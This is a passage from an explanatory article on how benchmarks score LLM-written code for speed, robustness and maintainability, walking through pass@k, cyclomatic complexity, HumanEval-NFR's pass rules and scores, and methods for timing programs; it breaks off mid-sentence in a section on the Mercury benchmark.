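# Evaluating the speed, robustness and maintainability of code written by language models

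## What is checked besides passing the tests

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks used to measure how well a large language model (LLM), a system trained to continue text and code, writes programs. Most code benchmarks measure only whether a program returns the right output. A program can do that and still run slowly, misbehave on input its author never planned for, or be so tangled that it is hard to change. Some benchmarks also test for these faults, using many of the same methods as the benchmarks for correct output.

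### How a code benchmark works

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's HumanEval, which set the pattern for later benchmarks. It contains 164 hand-written Python problems. Each has a function signature (the function's name and arguments), a docstring (a plain-English description of what the function should do, often with examples), a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. A unit test runs the function on one input and compares the result with the expected output. The model receives the signature and docstring, but not the tests, and writes the body of the function. The researchers then run the function in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because nobody has vetted the code, and count it as correct only if it passes every test.

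Before researchers ran generated programs against tests, they mostly compared the program's text with that of a reference solution. This works badly for code because many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU, a text-overlap score, for their model's output and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Running the code avoids this problem and checks functional correctness, which means that the program returns the right output for valid inputs, at least for those in the tests.

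An LLM can write a different program each time it receives the same prompt, so one attempt per task gives a noisy score. The standard measure is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all tests of a task. Researchers generate n programs for a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the c programs that pass. For that task:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

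C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task and three pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For pass@5, there are 21 ways to pick five programs from the seven wrong ones and 252 ways to pick five from all ten, which gives 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. If none of the ten programs for a second task passes, that task scores 0, and pass@5 averaged over the two tasks is 0.46. Chen and colleagues show that computing pass@5 directly from the success rate, as 1 − (1 − 0.30)^5 for the first task, gives an estimate that is too low on average. Here it gives 0.83.

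Pass@k scores depend a good deal on k. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of HumanEval tasks with one program per task and 70.2% with a hundred. The larger figure is relevant to someone who can generate a hundred programs and already has the tests to find a good one. Most people asking for a function have no such tests, so pass@1 is closer to their situation.

### Two programs that pass the same tests

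Take an invented task: given a list of integers, return True if any value occurs more than once. Here are two solutions.

```python
# nested-loop version
def has_duplicate(numbers):
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if numbers[i] == numbers[j]:
                return True
    return False

# set version
def has_duplicate(numbers):
    if not isinstance(numbers, list):
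        raise TypeError("numbers must be a list")
    return len(set(numbers)) < len(numbers)
```

Three tests, with the inputs [3, 1, 2], [3, 1, 3] and the empty list, pass both. HumanEval's method would score them the same.

The two duplicate checks differ in speed. On 10,000 different integers, the nested loops make 49,995,000 comparisons, while the set version makes 10,000 insertions into a set, where Python can find an item without scanning the rest. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the work of the nested loops and doubles the work of the set version. But if a long list begins with two equal numbers, the nested loops stop after one comparison and finish first. The result of a speed test therefore depends heavily on its inputs, and three-item lists are too short to show the difference.

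They also differ on bad input. Call each function with the string "hello" in place of a list. The nested-loop version returns True, because the letter l occurs twice, and the caller never learns that something went wrong. The set version stops with an error message. The task description covers only lists of integers, so somebody has to decide which response is right before anyone can test for it. (Neither version checks that the items in the list are integers.)

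The two versions also differ in structure, since the nested-loop version has an `if` inside two loops and the set version has a single `if` at the top.

### Three properties and where they sit in the ISO model

A non-functional property is a quality of code other than its input-output behaviour on valid inputs. One is time performance, which is how long the code takes to run and how that time grows with the size of the input. Another is robustness, which is how the code behaves on invalid or unexpected input. A third is maintainability, which is how easily people or models can understand and change the code. HumanEval-NFR, an extension of HumanEval, includes checks for all three.

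Software engineers had terms for these properties well before LLMs. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010:2023, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), divides product quality into nine characteristics. Functional suitability includes functional correctness, performance efficiency includes speed (under the name "time behaviour"), reliability covers robustness, and maintainability is its own characteristic. The other five are security, safety, compatibility, flexibility and interaction capability, which concerns how people use a product through its interface. The full text, reprinted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), divides maintainability into modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. The model does not name readability, but researchers usually place it under analysability.

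Robustness fits the ISO/IEC categories least well. The closest category is fault tolerance, a part of reliability that ISO/IEC defines as operating as intended despite hardware or software faults. Passing a string where a list belongs, as in `has_duplicate("hello")`, is not a fault in that sense. The draft companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), comes closer to covering this case, with a note that ties fault tolerance to "infringement of its specified interface".

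Robustness is also easy to confuse with security. ISO/IEC defines security in terms of protecting data and defending against malicious actors, whereas robustness matters even when there is no attacker. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short web program for registering users that has both kinds of defect. The security hole is that it pastes the username straight into a database command, so an attacker can type database commands as a username. The robustness defect is that it has no code to handle a database operation that fails. A check that sends the wrong type of data would miss the security hole, because the attacker's username is an ordinary string. Robustness and security overlap, for example, when malformed input can crash a server, since an attacker can send that input on purpose. ISO/IEC classifies the ability to keep running under attack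 as part of security.

In the literature on LLMs, "robustness" often means instead that a model's results stay stable when someone rewords the prompt. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (Pereira, 2026) uses the word this way and measures it as the spread of scores across ten wordings of the same request. This spread describes a model and its prompts, so a model that wrote the nested-loop version of has_duplicate under all ten wordings would look perfectly stable, even though every one of its programs would accept "hello".

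### Counting cyclomatic complexity

The most common number for code structure is cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, introduced. It counts the independent paths through a function. To compute it, draw the function as a graph in which each node is a step and each edge is a possible move from one step to the next. Then:

complexity = E − N + 2P

E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes, and P the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. Watson and McCabe (1996) work through Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor in *Structured Testing*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. The algorithm's graph has 15 edges and 14 nodes, so its complexity is 15 − 14 + 2 = 3.

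The nested-loop version of has_duplicate has six nodes: the outer loop's test, the inner loop's test, the `if`, the two return statements, and a common exit. It has eight edges: two from each of the three tests and one from each return to the exit. So the complexity is 8 − 6 + 2 = 4.

A quicker way to find the complexity of a function with one entrance and one exit is to count its decisions and add one. Two loops and an `if` make three decisions, so the complexity is again 4. The set version has one decision and scores 2. Tools can report different numbers for the same function because they may count compound conditions differently. For example, `if x == 0 and y > 1` is one decision if a tool counts `if` statements and two if it counts each comparison.

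McCabe's measure ignores length, so adding fifty lines with no branches leaves it unchanged. It also penalises some good habits. In the set version, the line that rejects anything other than a list accounts for one of the two points, so making the code more robust slightly worsens its maintainability score. It is disputed whether the measure predicts how hard code is to maintain.

### Why pass rates now separate models less

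For a few years, pass rates alone were enough to distinguish models, but they no longer are, at least on the best-known benchmarks. In the spring of 2026, Pereira ran GPT-5.4 on HumanEval with a one-line request for good performance added to each prompt, and the model solved 93% of the tasks at the first attempt. A repeat in August gave 92%, with one task newly solved and three newly failed. A one-point difference between two strong models on the benchmark's 164 tasks is therefore about as large as the difference between two runs of the same model.

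Scores are also near the maximum on benchmarks that use whole software projects. The most cited is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must resolve real issues in existing repositories. The leading system had reached 97.00% by September 1, 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026). OpenAI had already stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, saying it was "increasingly contaminated", which means that the tasks or their solutions have entered training data. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand to avoid this, but the problems have been public since 2021.

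Contamination can distort comparisons as well as narrow the differences they show. Kadam tested ten techniques for improving generated code on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. On the two models with the best starting scores, almost every technique lowered the pass rate, in one case by 9.94 points. On programming contests held after the models' training cutoffs, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam attributes much of the drop on HumanEval+ to the benchmark itself, which is probably contaminated and close to its ceiling.

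A high pass rate is a poor indicator of the other properties. Kadam cites an earlier result from EffiBench, a speed benchmark, where GPT-4's code took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human-written reference solutions. GPT-4 is old now, but Kadam also tested thirteen current models and found that maintainability and security improved as models became more capable, while efficiency did not.

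### What practitioners said they value

Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, held two online workshops with 15 software professionals from seven organisations to discuss which qualities matter in generated code. Maintainability and readability came first. Participants from companies with large codebases, some with components 10 to 15 years old, worried most and thought LLMs lacked the context to make sensible changes. Several had found that small fragments of generated code were usually acceptable, but larger systems became hard to read and maintain. Participants also raised security, mainly for C and C++, and complained that maintainability is hard to measure.

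This evidence is weak because three of the 15 participants had co-written the study and most of the organisations belonged to one industry-academic network. Each session also opened with a presentation of the researchers' literature review, which could have influenced the discussion. However, participants put maintainability ahead of security, which was the most studied quality in that review.

Sun and colleagues think the result reflects a mismatch with research, though I would place the mismatch elsewhere. In their review of 109 papers, security made up 33.6% of the qualities studied, performance efficiency 23.3%, maintainability 17.2% and readability 12.9%.

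Including the 1.7% for modularity, the qualities that affect how easily code can be changed total 31.8%, nearly as much as security. So researchers do study maintainability, but mostly by running automatic analysers on short pieces of code, where the participants saw little trouble. Reliability, the heading closest to robustness, accounted for only 5.2%.

### The parts every check shares

Checks for speed, robustness and maintainability look quite different, but each needs an input, a measuring tool, a reference or threshold, and a way to combine the results.

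| Check | Input | Instrument | Reference or threshold | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Valid test inputs | Run the program and read its output | The expected output | pass@k, averaged over tasks |
| Time performance | Valid inputs, preferably large | A clock, or a count of processor instructions | A reference solution's time, or a time limit | Average ratio, or share of programs within the limit |
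| Robustness | Invalid inputs | Run the program and record its response | The response the benchmark's author expects | Share of tasks with the expected response |
| Maintainability | The source code, or a change to make to it | Static analysis (measuring code without running it), tests after the change, or a reviewer | A complexity limit, or a reference solution's value | Share of programs within the limit, or an average |

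A check can detect only the problems its input exposes, as in the speed example with three-item lists. The measuring tool also introduces error. Timings vary slightly between identical runs, and a complexity counter gives the same number every time but measures only branching.

Benchmark authors have the most freedom in choosing thresholds. ISO/IEC's draft on measurement includes a formula for complexity, X = 1 − A/B, where B is the number of modules (functions, in this case) and A is the number that exceed a limit. The draft leaves the limit to each project because the right value depends on the language and the kind of software. With a limit of 3, the nested-loop version of has_duplicate fails and the set version passes, so X is 0.5. Raising the limit to 10 lets both versions pass, which increases X to 1 without any change to the code.

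Aggregating results can hide as much as applying a threshold. Suppose one program runs as fast as its reference solution and another takes nine times as long. The average ratio of running time to reference time is 5, which describes neither program. The share of programs that run within twice the reference time is one half, and it would still be one half if the slow program took ninety times as long.

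## One benchmark with all three checks: HumanEval-NFR

HumanEval-NFR checks time performance, robustness and maintainability on the same 164 problems, so it is easy to see where the checks conflict. *ARCHCODE* (Han, Kim and Yoo, 2024) introduced it as the first benchmark to test non-functional requirements (NFR) alongside functional ones. It keeps HumanEval's problem descriptions and tests, and adds more tests. It also has a fourth category, reliability, which here means that the program runs without crashing.

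The paper is mainly about ARCHCODE, a way of prompting a model to write better code without retraining it. The prompt includes a worked example with a task, its requirements and a solution. For a new task, the model lists the requirements, including ones the description leaves out, such as how to handle invalid input. From that list it writes programs and, separately, test cases that each check one requirement. ARCHCODE runs the programs on these tests and ranks them by how many they pass, with extra weight for any requirement the user cares about most.

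### How Han and colleagues built the tests

Han and colleagues made the benchmark's tests by having ARCHCODE write candidate tests for the HumanEval problems and then cleaning them up. ARCHCODE used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from the early days of ChatGPT, to write the candidates.

For functional tests, they ran HumanEval's reference solution on each candidate test and threw out any it failed. This was necessary because many generated tests expected the wrong answer. In a separate measurement on HumanEval, reference solutions passed 89% of ARCHCODE's ordinary functional tests but only 49% of its edge-case tests, which use valid but unusual inputs such as an empty list.

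The researchers could not use the reference solutions to check the other tests in this way, because HumanEval's solutions did not have to be fast or handle bad input. Three of the researchers therefore reviewed these tests by hand. They moved misclassified tests to the right category, removed duplicates and adjusted tests that were impractical or too complicated. They also required tests to be compatible with the original reference solution. For robustness tests, compatibility cannot mean that the solution has to pass, since the solution for problem 0 crashes when it receives a string.

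The benchmark has an average of 8.1 original functional tests per problem, plus 3.1 new general tests and 2.6 new edge cases. For the non-functional properties, it averages 1.8 time tests, 2.3 robustness tests and 1.0 maintainability test per problem, with no separate tests for reliability.

Han and colleagues don't report how often the three reviewers agreed. They print some of ARCHCODE's generated tests with their own verdicts, and at least one verdict is wrong. Problem 83 asks how many n-digit positive integers start or end with 1. One generated test expects 19 for two-digit numbers, and the researchers marked it correct. Ten two-digit numbers start with 1 and nine end with 1, but 11 is in both groups, so the answer is 18. These tests come from ARCHCODE's ranking step, so the mistake may never have reached the benchmark, where the reference solution would have caught it. The time and robustness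 tests had no reference solution to catch such mistakes.

### The pass rule in each category

**Time performance.** Han and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory which implies that no program can work out the time complexity of every other program. So they borrow the method of programming contests, which is to run the code on large inputs with a time limit, here 5 seconds for every problem. The sample tests also compare the output with the expected answer. One passes a string of a million letter a's to a function that removes vowels, and expects an empty string back. A program that is fast but wrong therefore fails. (Other benchmarks compare running times with a reference solution's instead.)

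**Robustness.** The program receives invalid input, such as a string where an integer belongs. It passes if it returns None, an empty list, False or another value that Python treats as false, and fails if it raises an exception. Han and colleagues attribute this choice to unspecified "technical reasons", though many programmers would consider an exception the better response. Both versions of has_duplicate therefore fail this check on "hello". On "world", whose letters all differ, the nested-loop version returns False and passes, although it never checks whether its input is valid.

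**Maintainability.** Radon, a Python code analysis tool, computes the program's cyclomatic complexity, and the program passes if this is within a limit. The limit is 5 if the reference solution's complexity is below 5, and 10 if it is above 5. The rule doesn't cover a reference complexity of exactly 5. The paper also describes a pass as scoring "lower than" the limit, but the sample tests also pass programs that score exactly the limit.

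McCabe's cyclomatic complexity does not depend on nesting, so a function with two `if` statements has a complexity of 3 whether one is inside the other or they follow one another. Han and colleagues mistakenly write that the metric works by "accounting for the depth of nested indented blocks", but this should not affect the scores, because Radon counts decisions. The sample tests use Radon's total for all the submitted code, so moving branches into a helper function does not lower the total, even though the paper mentions splitting code into modules as a way to reduce complexity.

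**Reliability.** The benchmark runs all the problem's tests and checks only for runtime errors, so a function that just returns None would pass. These tests include the robustness ones, so a program that raises an exception on bad input loses both the reliability and robustness points.

### Problem 0 under every check

Problem 0 of HumanEval is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The reference solution in Hugging Face's copy of the dataset uses two nested loops to compare every number with every other. One `if` stops it from comparing a number with itself, and a second tests the distance.

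If the list has a million numbers, a typical size for ARCHCODE's large-input tests, and no two are closer than the threshold, the program cannot stop early and the inner loop runs 10^12 times. Ordinary Python can do perhaps ten million such steps a second, so the program would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In 5 seconds it could finish a list of about 7,000 numbers. Comparing each pair only once would cut the 28 hours to about 14.

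Sorting the list first is far quicker, because the two closest numbers must then be next to each other:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    for a, b in zip(ordered, ordered[1:]):
        if b - a < threshold:
            return True
    return False
```

Sorting n numbers takes roughly n × log2(n) comparisons, or about 20 million for a million numbers. Python's built-in sort runs as compiled code and takes around a second at most. The loop then makes 999,999 comparisons, which adds perhaps a tenth of a second.

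This table gives the expected results for both programs, and for each with one extra line that returns None if `numbers` is not a list:

| Program | Time for a million numbers | Result for a string in place of the list | Cyclomatic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | About 28 hours (fail) | Crash (fail) | 5 |
| Reference solution with a type check | About 28 hours (fail) | None (pass) | 6 |
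| Sorted version | About a second (pass) | Crash (fail) | 3 |
| Sorted version with a type check | About a second (pass) | None (pass) | 4 |

The reference solution has two loops and two `if` statements, so its complexity is 5, the one value that the rule for limits does not cover. If the limit is 5, the solution passes on maintainability as written, but adding the type check makes it pass on robustness and fail on maintainability. If the limit is 10, it passes on both with the type check added. ARCHCODE set a target of 10 in its requirements for this problem, and the researchers marked that as correct, which suggests that the limit is 10 but does not settle it.

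To meet those requirements, the function must return None if `numbers` is not a list, if any item in it is not a floating-point number, if the threshold is not a floating-point number, or if the threshold is negative. Adding a separate `if` for each condition and a loop over the items raises the sorted version's cyclomatic complexity from 3 to 8. That is within a limit of 10 but well over a limit of 5, although the code is still easy to follow.

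Han and colleagues inspected ten ARCHCODE programs for each of three problems: one where all ten passed, one where some did and one where none did. Problem 0 was the one where none passed, so it is not typical. All ten programs failed its large-input test. The researchers printed one of the ten requirement lists in full, and it may explain the failures. It sets a target running time of O(n²), meaning that doubling the length of the input quadruples the work, but also requires results within 5 seconds on extremely large inputs. The researchers marked both requirements as correct, explaining that the program has to calculate the difference between every pair of numbers. Sorting the numbers makes that unnecessary, and no O(n²) program in Python could process a million numbers in 5 seconds.

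Some of the ten may have failed because they returned wrong answers, not because they ran out of time. The recorded message, "Failed to handle large input size", belongs to a Python `assert` statement, which prints its message when a comparison is false. A program that runs out of time never reaches the comparison, so it would not produce this message unless the test runner reuses it for timeouts. For example, a program that follows the printed requirements would return None for a list of whole numbers, because they are not floating-point numbers.

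### What a category score includes

Han and colleagues state that outputs do not matter for reliability, but for the other categories they do not state whether a program must also pass the functional tests. If it need not, a function that always returns None gets full marks for maintainability because its complexity is 1, and for robustness because it gives the expected response to every invalid input. It also gets full marks for reliability.

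The scores suggest that functional tests count towards maintainability. CODET, an earlier method, has a model write ordinary tests and uses them to choose among its programs. These tests don't measure complexity, yet CODET raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's maintainability score from 53.23 to 57.80. This could be because wrong programs automatically fail the maintainability check, but it could also be because simpler programs are more often right, so the evidence is only suggestive.

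The overall verdict on a program seems to include functional tests. In problem 11, the program has to combine two strings of 0s and 1s with the XOR operation, which gives 1 where the digits differ. Three of the ten inspected programs passed. Two crashed on an empty string, one failed on a large input, one had a complexity above 10, and three failed when the strings had different lengths. The problem description does not mention strings of different lengths. Under ARCHCODE's requirements, the program should return None for them, which the researchers marked as correct because the operation is impossible. Padding the shorter string with zeros would be just as defensible.

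### Scores

Han and colleagues generated ten programs per problem. The pass@1 scores, in percent, were:

| Method | Time | Robustness | Maintainability | Reliability | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.48 | 4.21 | 53.23 | 20.98 | 2.62 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, requirements named | 48.23 | 14.02 | 43.54 | 62.07 | 10.70 |
| CODET | 58.50 | 4.61 | 57.80 | 47.62 | 3.03 |
| ARCHCODE without ranking | 51.52 | 25.24 | 44.15 | 54.33 | 15.85 |
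| ARCHCODE | 62.86 | 40.86 | 56.43 | 68.53 | 25.19 |
| ARCHCODE, requirements named | 62.99 | 43.46 | 54.21 | 92.46 | 29.50 |

All the methods in the table use GPT-3.5-Turbo. The comparison between the plain model and ARCHCODE is not quite fair, because ARCHCODE generates ten programs and submits the one it ranks highest, whereas the plain model's score is for a single attempt. CODET is a better baseline for the full method because it also chooses among several programs, while the plain model is better compared with ARCHCODE without ranking.

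The overall score mostly follows the robustness score. ARCHCODE raised robustness from 4.21 to 40.86 and the overall score from 2.62 to 25.19, both nearly tenfold increases. So the paper's main result on this benchmark depends heavily on the rule that programs must return a false-like value for invalid input. ARCHCODE's worked example follows the same rule. Its generated requirements specify None, and its solution writes an error message and returns None. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from telling the model what the tests require. On plain HumanEval, which has no such rule, ARCHCODE's gain was much smaller, from 73.17 to 86.36.

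Naming the requirements also helped. In the "requirements named" rows, the prompt lists all four properties with a one-line definition of each. This tripled the plain model's robustness and reliability scores and quadrupled its overall score. The prompt defines robustness only as being "resilient to invalid inputs" and doesn't specify what to return, so a model that raised a clear exception would follow the instruction and still fail.

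Naming the requirements lowered the plain model's maintainability score by almost 10 points and its time score by about 5. In Problem 0, each input check adds a branch, which can lower the maintainability score. The drop in the time score is harder to explain, because a few type checks take almost no time. One possible cause is a badly written check that rejects valid large inputs.

The instruction had a much smaller effect when the model had to write a plan before the code. Robustness rose from 7.32 to 7.62 and the overall score from 5.00 to 5.30, although reliability still increased by 20 points.

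### Asking for one property over another

Han and colleagues also tested whether a user can steer ARCHCODE towards a particular property, for example by ranking with only the generated tests for that property. In every category, this gave a higher pass@1 than ranking with all the tests.

The other ways change the prompt, and the researchers measured them without any ranking. The prompt either lists all four requirements and adds a sentence about which matter most, or leaves out the ones the user does not care about.

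| Requirements in the prompt | Time | Robustness | Maintainability | Reliability | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, no preference | 51.52 | 25.24 | 44.15 | 54.33 | 15.85 |
| All four, time most important | 52.38 | 25.30 | 44.15 | 86.10 | 15.79 |
| All four, the other three most important | 51.28 | 25.61 | 45.55 | 82.44 | 15.55 |
| Time only | 53.29 | 7.93 | 49.45 | 35.98 | 3.84 |
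| The other three only | 52.01 | 27.68 | 44.15 | 49.82 | 17.50 |

Adding a sentence to the prompt that stated a preference made little difference to the preferred properties. Only reliability changed much, rising by about 30 points whichever preference the prompt stated, so the sentence had an effect but did not make the model follow the stated preference.

Leaving requirements out had a much larger effect. With only the time requirement in the prompt, robustness fell from 25.24 to 7.93 and maintainability rose by about 5 points. Han and colleagues think the model left out the lines that handle invalid input, which made the code simpler. In their example, problem 79, the function must convert a number to binary and put "db" at each end. With only the time requirement, the model used Python's built-in conversion and wrote no branches, so the complexity is 1. With the other three, it wrote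 a type check, a special case for zero and a loop, so the complexity is 4. The longer program still has a robustness bug, because it returns "dbdb" for a negative number where the requirements specify None.

The best overall score, 17.50, came from leaving out the time requirement. Han and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between time performance and the other properties, but the table shows little evidence of one. The time score was slightly higher without the requirement (52.01) than with it (51.52), a difference of about 8 programs out of 1,640. The trade-off between robustness and maintainability is much clearer.

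### Why robustness scored lowest, and later models

Every method in the paper scored lower on robustness than on the other three categories. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because HumanEval's problems are simple. It may be easy to write short code that handles large inputs, has few branches and does not crash, but harder to anticipate every invalid input.

I doubt that this is the main reason. The benchmark has only about two invalid-input tests per problem, so a program does not have to anticipate much. The pass rule seems a more likely cause. A HumanEval description usually covers only valid input, and a typical short Python function crashes when given the wrong type. The reliability score fits this explanation, since about four in five of the plain model's programs raised an error on at least one test, even though 73% pass all of HumanEval's original tests.

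Han and colleagues ran only GPT-3.5-Turbo on HumanEval-NFR, and there seem to be no published scores for current models. Later studies of the same properties have gone back to benchmarks with ordinary tests. *RobuNFR* (2025), which examines how models respond to prompts that name non-functional requirements, uses HumanEval, MBPP (427 short Python problems), and versions of both with about 100 tests per problem. It measures readability with Pylint, another tool that analyses Python code.

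Pereira, who also used plain HumanEval, points out that its tests can fail a function that validates its input and raises an exception, because they require an exact output. HumanEval-NFR adds tests for invalid input, but its robustness check also rejects exceptions. A current model would probably do much better on the time tests than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, but its robustness score would depend largely on whether it was prompted to return None.

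## How running time is measured and scored

No program can determine the time complexity of every other program, so speed benchmarks run the code, measure its running time and convert that into a score. How a benchmark measures and scores running time can change which program ranks higher.

### Why benchmarks run the code

Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program's running time grows in proportion to the size of its input. For any program P, we can build a second program, Q, that takes a list of n items and runs P for n steps. If P has not finished by then, Q stops. Otherwise, Q compares every item in the list with every other, which takes about n² steps.

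If P never finishes, Q's running time is always proportional to n. If P finishes after 1,000 steps, Q's running time grows with the square of n for every list longer than 1,000. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore settle whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can settle that for every P, so the checker cannot exist. (Rice's theorem, which Han and colleagues cite, strictly covers only what a program computes, and two programs can compute the same thing at very different speeds.)

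People can still easily analyse some programs, such as the nested-loop has_duplicate, but a benchmark has to grade whatever a model writes. Even *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which scores models on writing code with a requested time or memory complexity, infers the complexity by running the code. This inference can be wrong. For example, if P needs a trillion steps to finish, Q looks linear at every input size a benchmark would try.

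### Elapsed time, instruction counts and simulated processors

Elapsed time usually differs between runs of the same program, because other processes compete for the processor and reading a large input takes longer on some runs than on others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, ran C++ contest programs five times each on inputs that their tool, WEDGE, had generated to make the programs slow. Elapsed time varied by 12% on average between runs. The instruction count, the number of processor instructions a run executes, varied by 0.03%. They think input and output caused most of the variation in time, because many of the programs read thousands of kilobytes.

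Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *COFFE*, found the same pattern in Python. Elapsed time varied by more than 5% on short functions and by about 2.4% on longer contest programs, while instruction counts varied by at most 0.005%.

Timings from public judging sites are even noisier. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) submitted each of their programs five times to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises that times every submission. The slowest reading was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and in the worst case 8.5 times. When they timed programs on a machine that ran nothing else, the readings typically varied by only 1.3% to 2.8%, and seven repeats per program were enough to estimate the average to within about 1% to 3%. Careful timing can therefore separate programs whose speeds differ by 10%, but a single run on a busy machine often cannot.

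Instruction counts come from counters built into the processor, which the Linux tool perf can read at little cost. Peng and colleagues explain how the count relates to time with a textbook equation:

processor time = instruction count × cycles per instruction × length of one clock cycle

Two programs that each execute 2 billion instructions can have different running times. At 0.4 nanoseconds per cycle, a program that averages 1.5 cycles per instruction takes 1.2 seconds. One that keeps jumping around in memory, so that the processor often waits for data, might average 3 cycles per instruction and take 2.4 seconds. Instruction counts also leave out time spent waiting for a disk or a network, and they don't reflect the time saved by splitting work across several processor cores.

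Instruction counts and elapsed time sometimes disagree. Yang and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to speed up C++ programs. On one set of ordinary tests, the rewritten programs had an average speedup of 1.32 by instruction count but 0.93 by elapsed time, meaning they ran slower than the originals. On the slower WEDGE inputs, the speedups were 1.62 by instruction count and 1.18 by elapsed time. Kadam found that in about half the cases, techniques for making generated code more efficient cut its elapsed time without improving its instruction count. Some of these time savings are probably timing noise, and some may be real gains that instruction counts cannot show.

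Peng and colleagues defend the instruction count by showing that its correlation with elapsed time is 0.96 to 1.00. But when some programs run a thousand times longer than others, almost any measure of work will correlate strongly with time, even if it often puts two programs with similar running times in the wrong order.

Instruction counts for the same program can also differ between machines, as Peng and colleagues point out, although Yang and colleagues call these counts platform-agnostic. A count therefore means little until it is compared with a reference solution's count on the same machine.

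A third option is to simulate the processor. PIE, a 2023 project on using LLMs to optimise C++ programs, used the gem5 simulator. Simulation gives steady results and removes interference from other processes, but it is much slower than running the program directly. Yang and colleagues caution that simulated results may not match those from a physical processor.

### Timeouts

The simplest score is pass or fail under a time limit T:

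score = 1 if the output is right and the running time is at most T, otherwise 0

HumanEval-NFR uses a 5-second timeout. A timeout works well when the input is so large that an inefficient algorithm needs minutes and an efficient one less than a second, because a 12% timing error then makes no difference. However, it shows only whether a program finished within the limit. Programs that take 0.01 and 4.9 seconds both pass, while a program that takes 5.1 seconds fails along with one that never stops. A fixed limit is also easier to meet on faster hardware, so pass rates from 2024 and 2026 may not be comparable.

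### Ratios to a reference solution

Dividing by the time of a reference solution on the same machine removes much of the dependence on hardware:

ratio = time of the generated program / time of the reference solution

*EffiBench* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) averages this ratio over the tasks that a model solves. A ratio of 1 means that the generated code is as fast as the reference, and a higher ratio means it is slower. The benchmark has 1,000 LeetCode problems on standard algorithms such as sorting or binary search. For each problem, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a test input generator, and the researchers ran every program on 100 of the generated tests, with a limit of 10 seconds.

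How informative a ratio is depends on its reference solution. Huang and colleagues used the solutions with the most stars on LeetCode's discussion forum and describe them as the most efficient on the site, but people may star a solution because it is clear rather than fast.

The average also depends on which tasks a model solves. StarCoder2-15B, an open model much weaker than GPT-4, got a better ratio (2.59 against 3.12). Huang and colleagues noticed that open models with lower pass rates tended to get better ratios. They attribute this to the weaker models solving only the simpler problems, where efficient code is easier to write. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the EvalPerf benchmark, addresses this by comparing two models only on tasks that both solve.

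Liu and colleagues also show how an average of speedups can mislead. Suppose model A's code is half as fast as model B's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one. The average speedup of A over B is (99 × 0.5 + 100) / 100 = 1.495, so A appears to be about 50% faster, although its code is slower on all but one task. The geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 speedups together and takes the hundredth root, is 0.53. This reflects A's speed on most tasks much better, and Rua and colleagues use geometric means for this kind of comparison.

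### COFFE: beating the reference

COFFE also uses reference solutions, but as a threshold for generated code to beat. It contains 398 single-function tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, and 358 complete-program tasks from two collections of contest problems. Each task has its original correctness tests and about five stress inputs chosen to make inefficient code visibly slow.

An LLM cannot reliably type out a list of a million numbers, so it generates stress inputs with code. It first writes assertions that any valid input must satisfy, such as n > 0, and then a short expression or function that produces a large input. The assertions catch invalid inputs. If an assertion and the inputs keep conflicting, another LLM call decides which is wrong. Peng and colleagues generated 20 stress inputs per task and kept the five that took the most instructions to run.

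The score, efficient@k, is pass@k with a stricter condition. From n generated programs, let c_f be the number that are correct and also execute fewer instructions than the best reference solution. For one task:

efficient@k = 1 − C(n − c_f, k) / C(n, k)

If three of ten programs are correct and one of those beats the reference, pass@1 is 0.30 and efficient@1 is 0.10.

Peng and colleagues tested 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier. DeepSeek Coder V2 had the highest efficient@1 on single functions, at 46.97%, with a pass@1 of 79.90%. On complete programs, Llama 3.1 had the highest efficient@1, at 46.51%, with a pass@1 of 89.11%.

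The paper concludes that models are worse at writing efficient programs than efficient functions, but it holds programs to a higher standard. Each function task has one reference solution, while each program task has 67 on average, and a model must beat the best of them. The single reference for a function task was often slow, and GPT-4o's correct functions had an average speedup of 8.28 over it.

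Under this pass/fail hurdle, a program that uses 1% more instructions than the reference scores the same as one that uses a hundred times as many. If a model reproduces the reference solution exactly, differences of a few thousandths of a percent in instruction count between runs decide whether it passes.

### Position among other solutions

A single reference solution gives no idea of how much room there is between good and bad code. Mercury, a benchmark of 256 Python tasks from LeetCode, instead compares each program with an average of 18.4 solutions that people submitted to the site. Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, ran these solutions themselves to get a set of running times, R, for each task. A program with running time r then scores:

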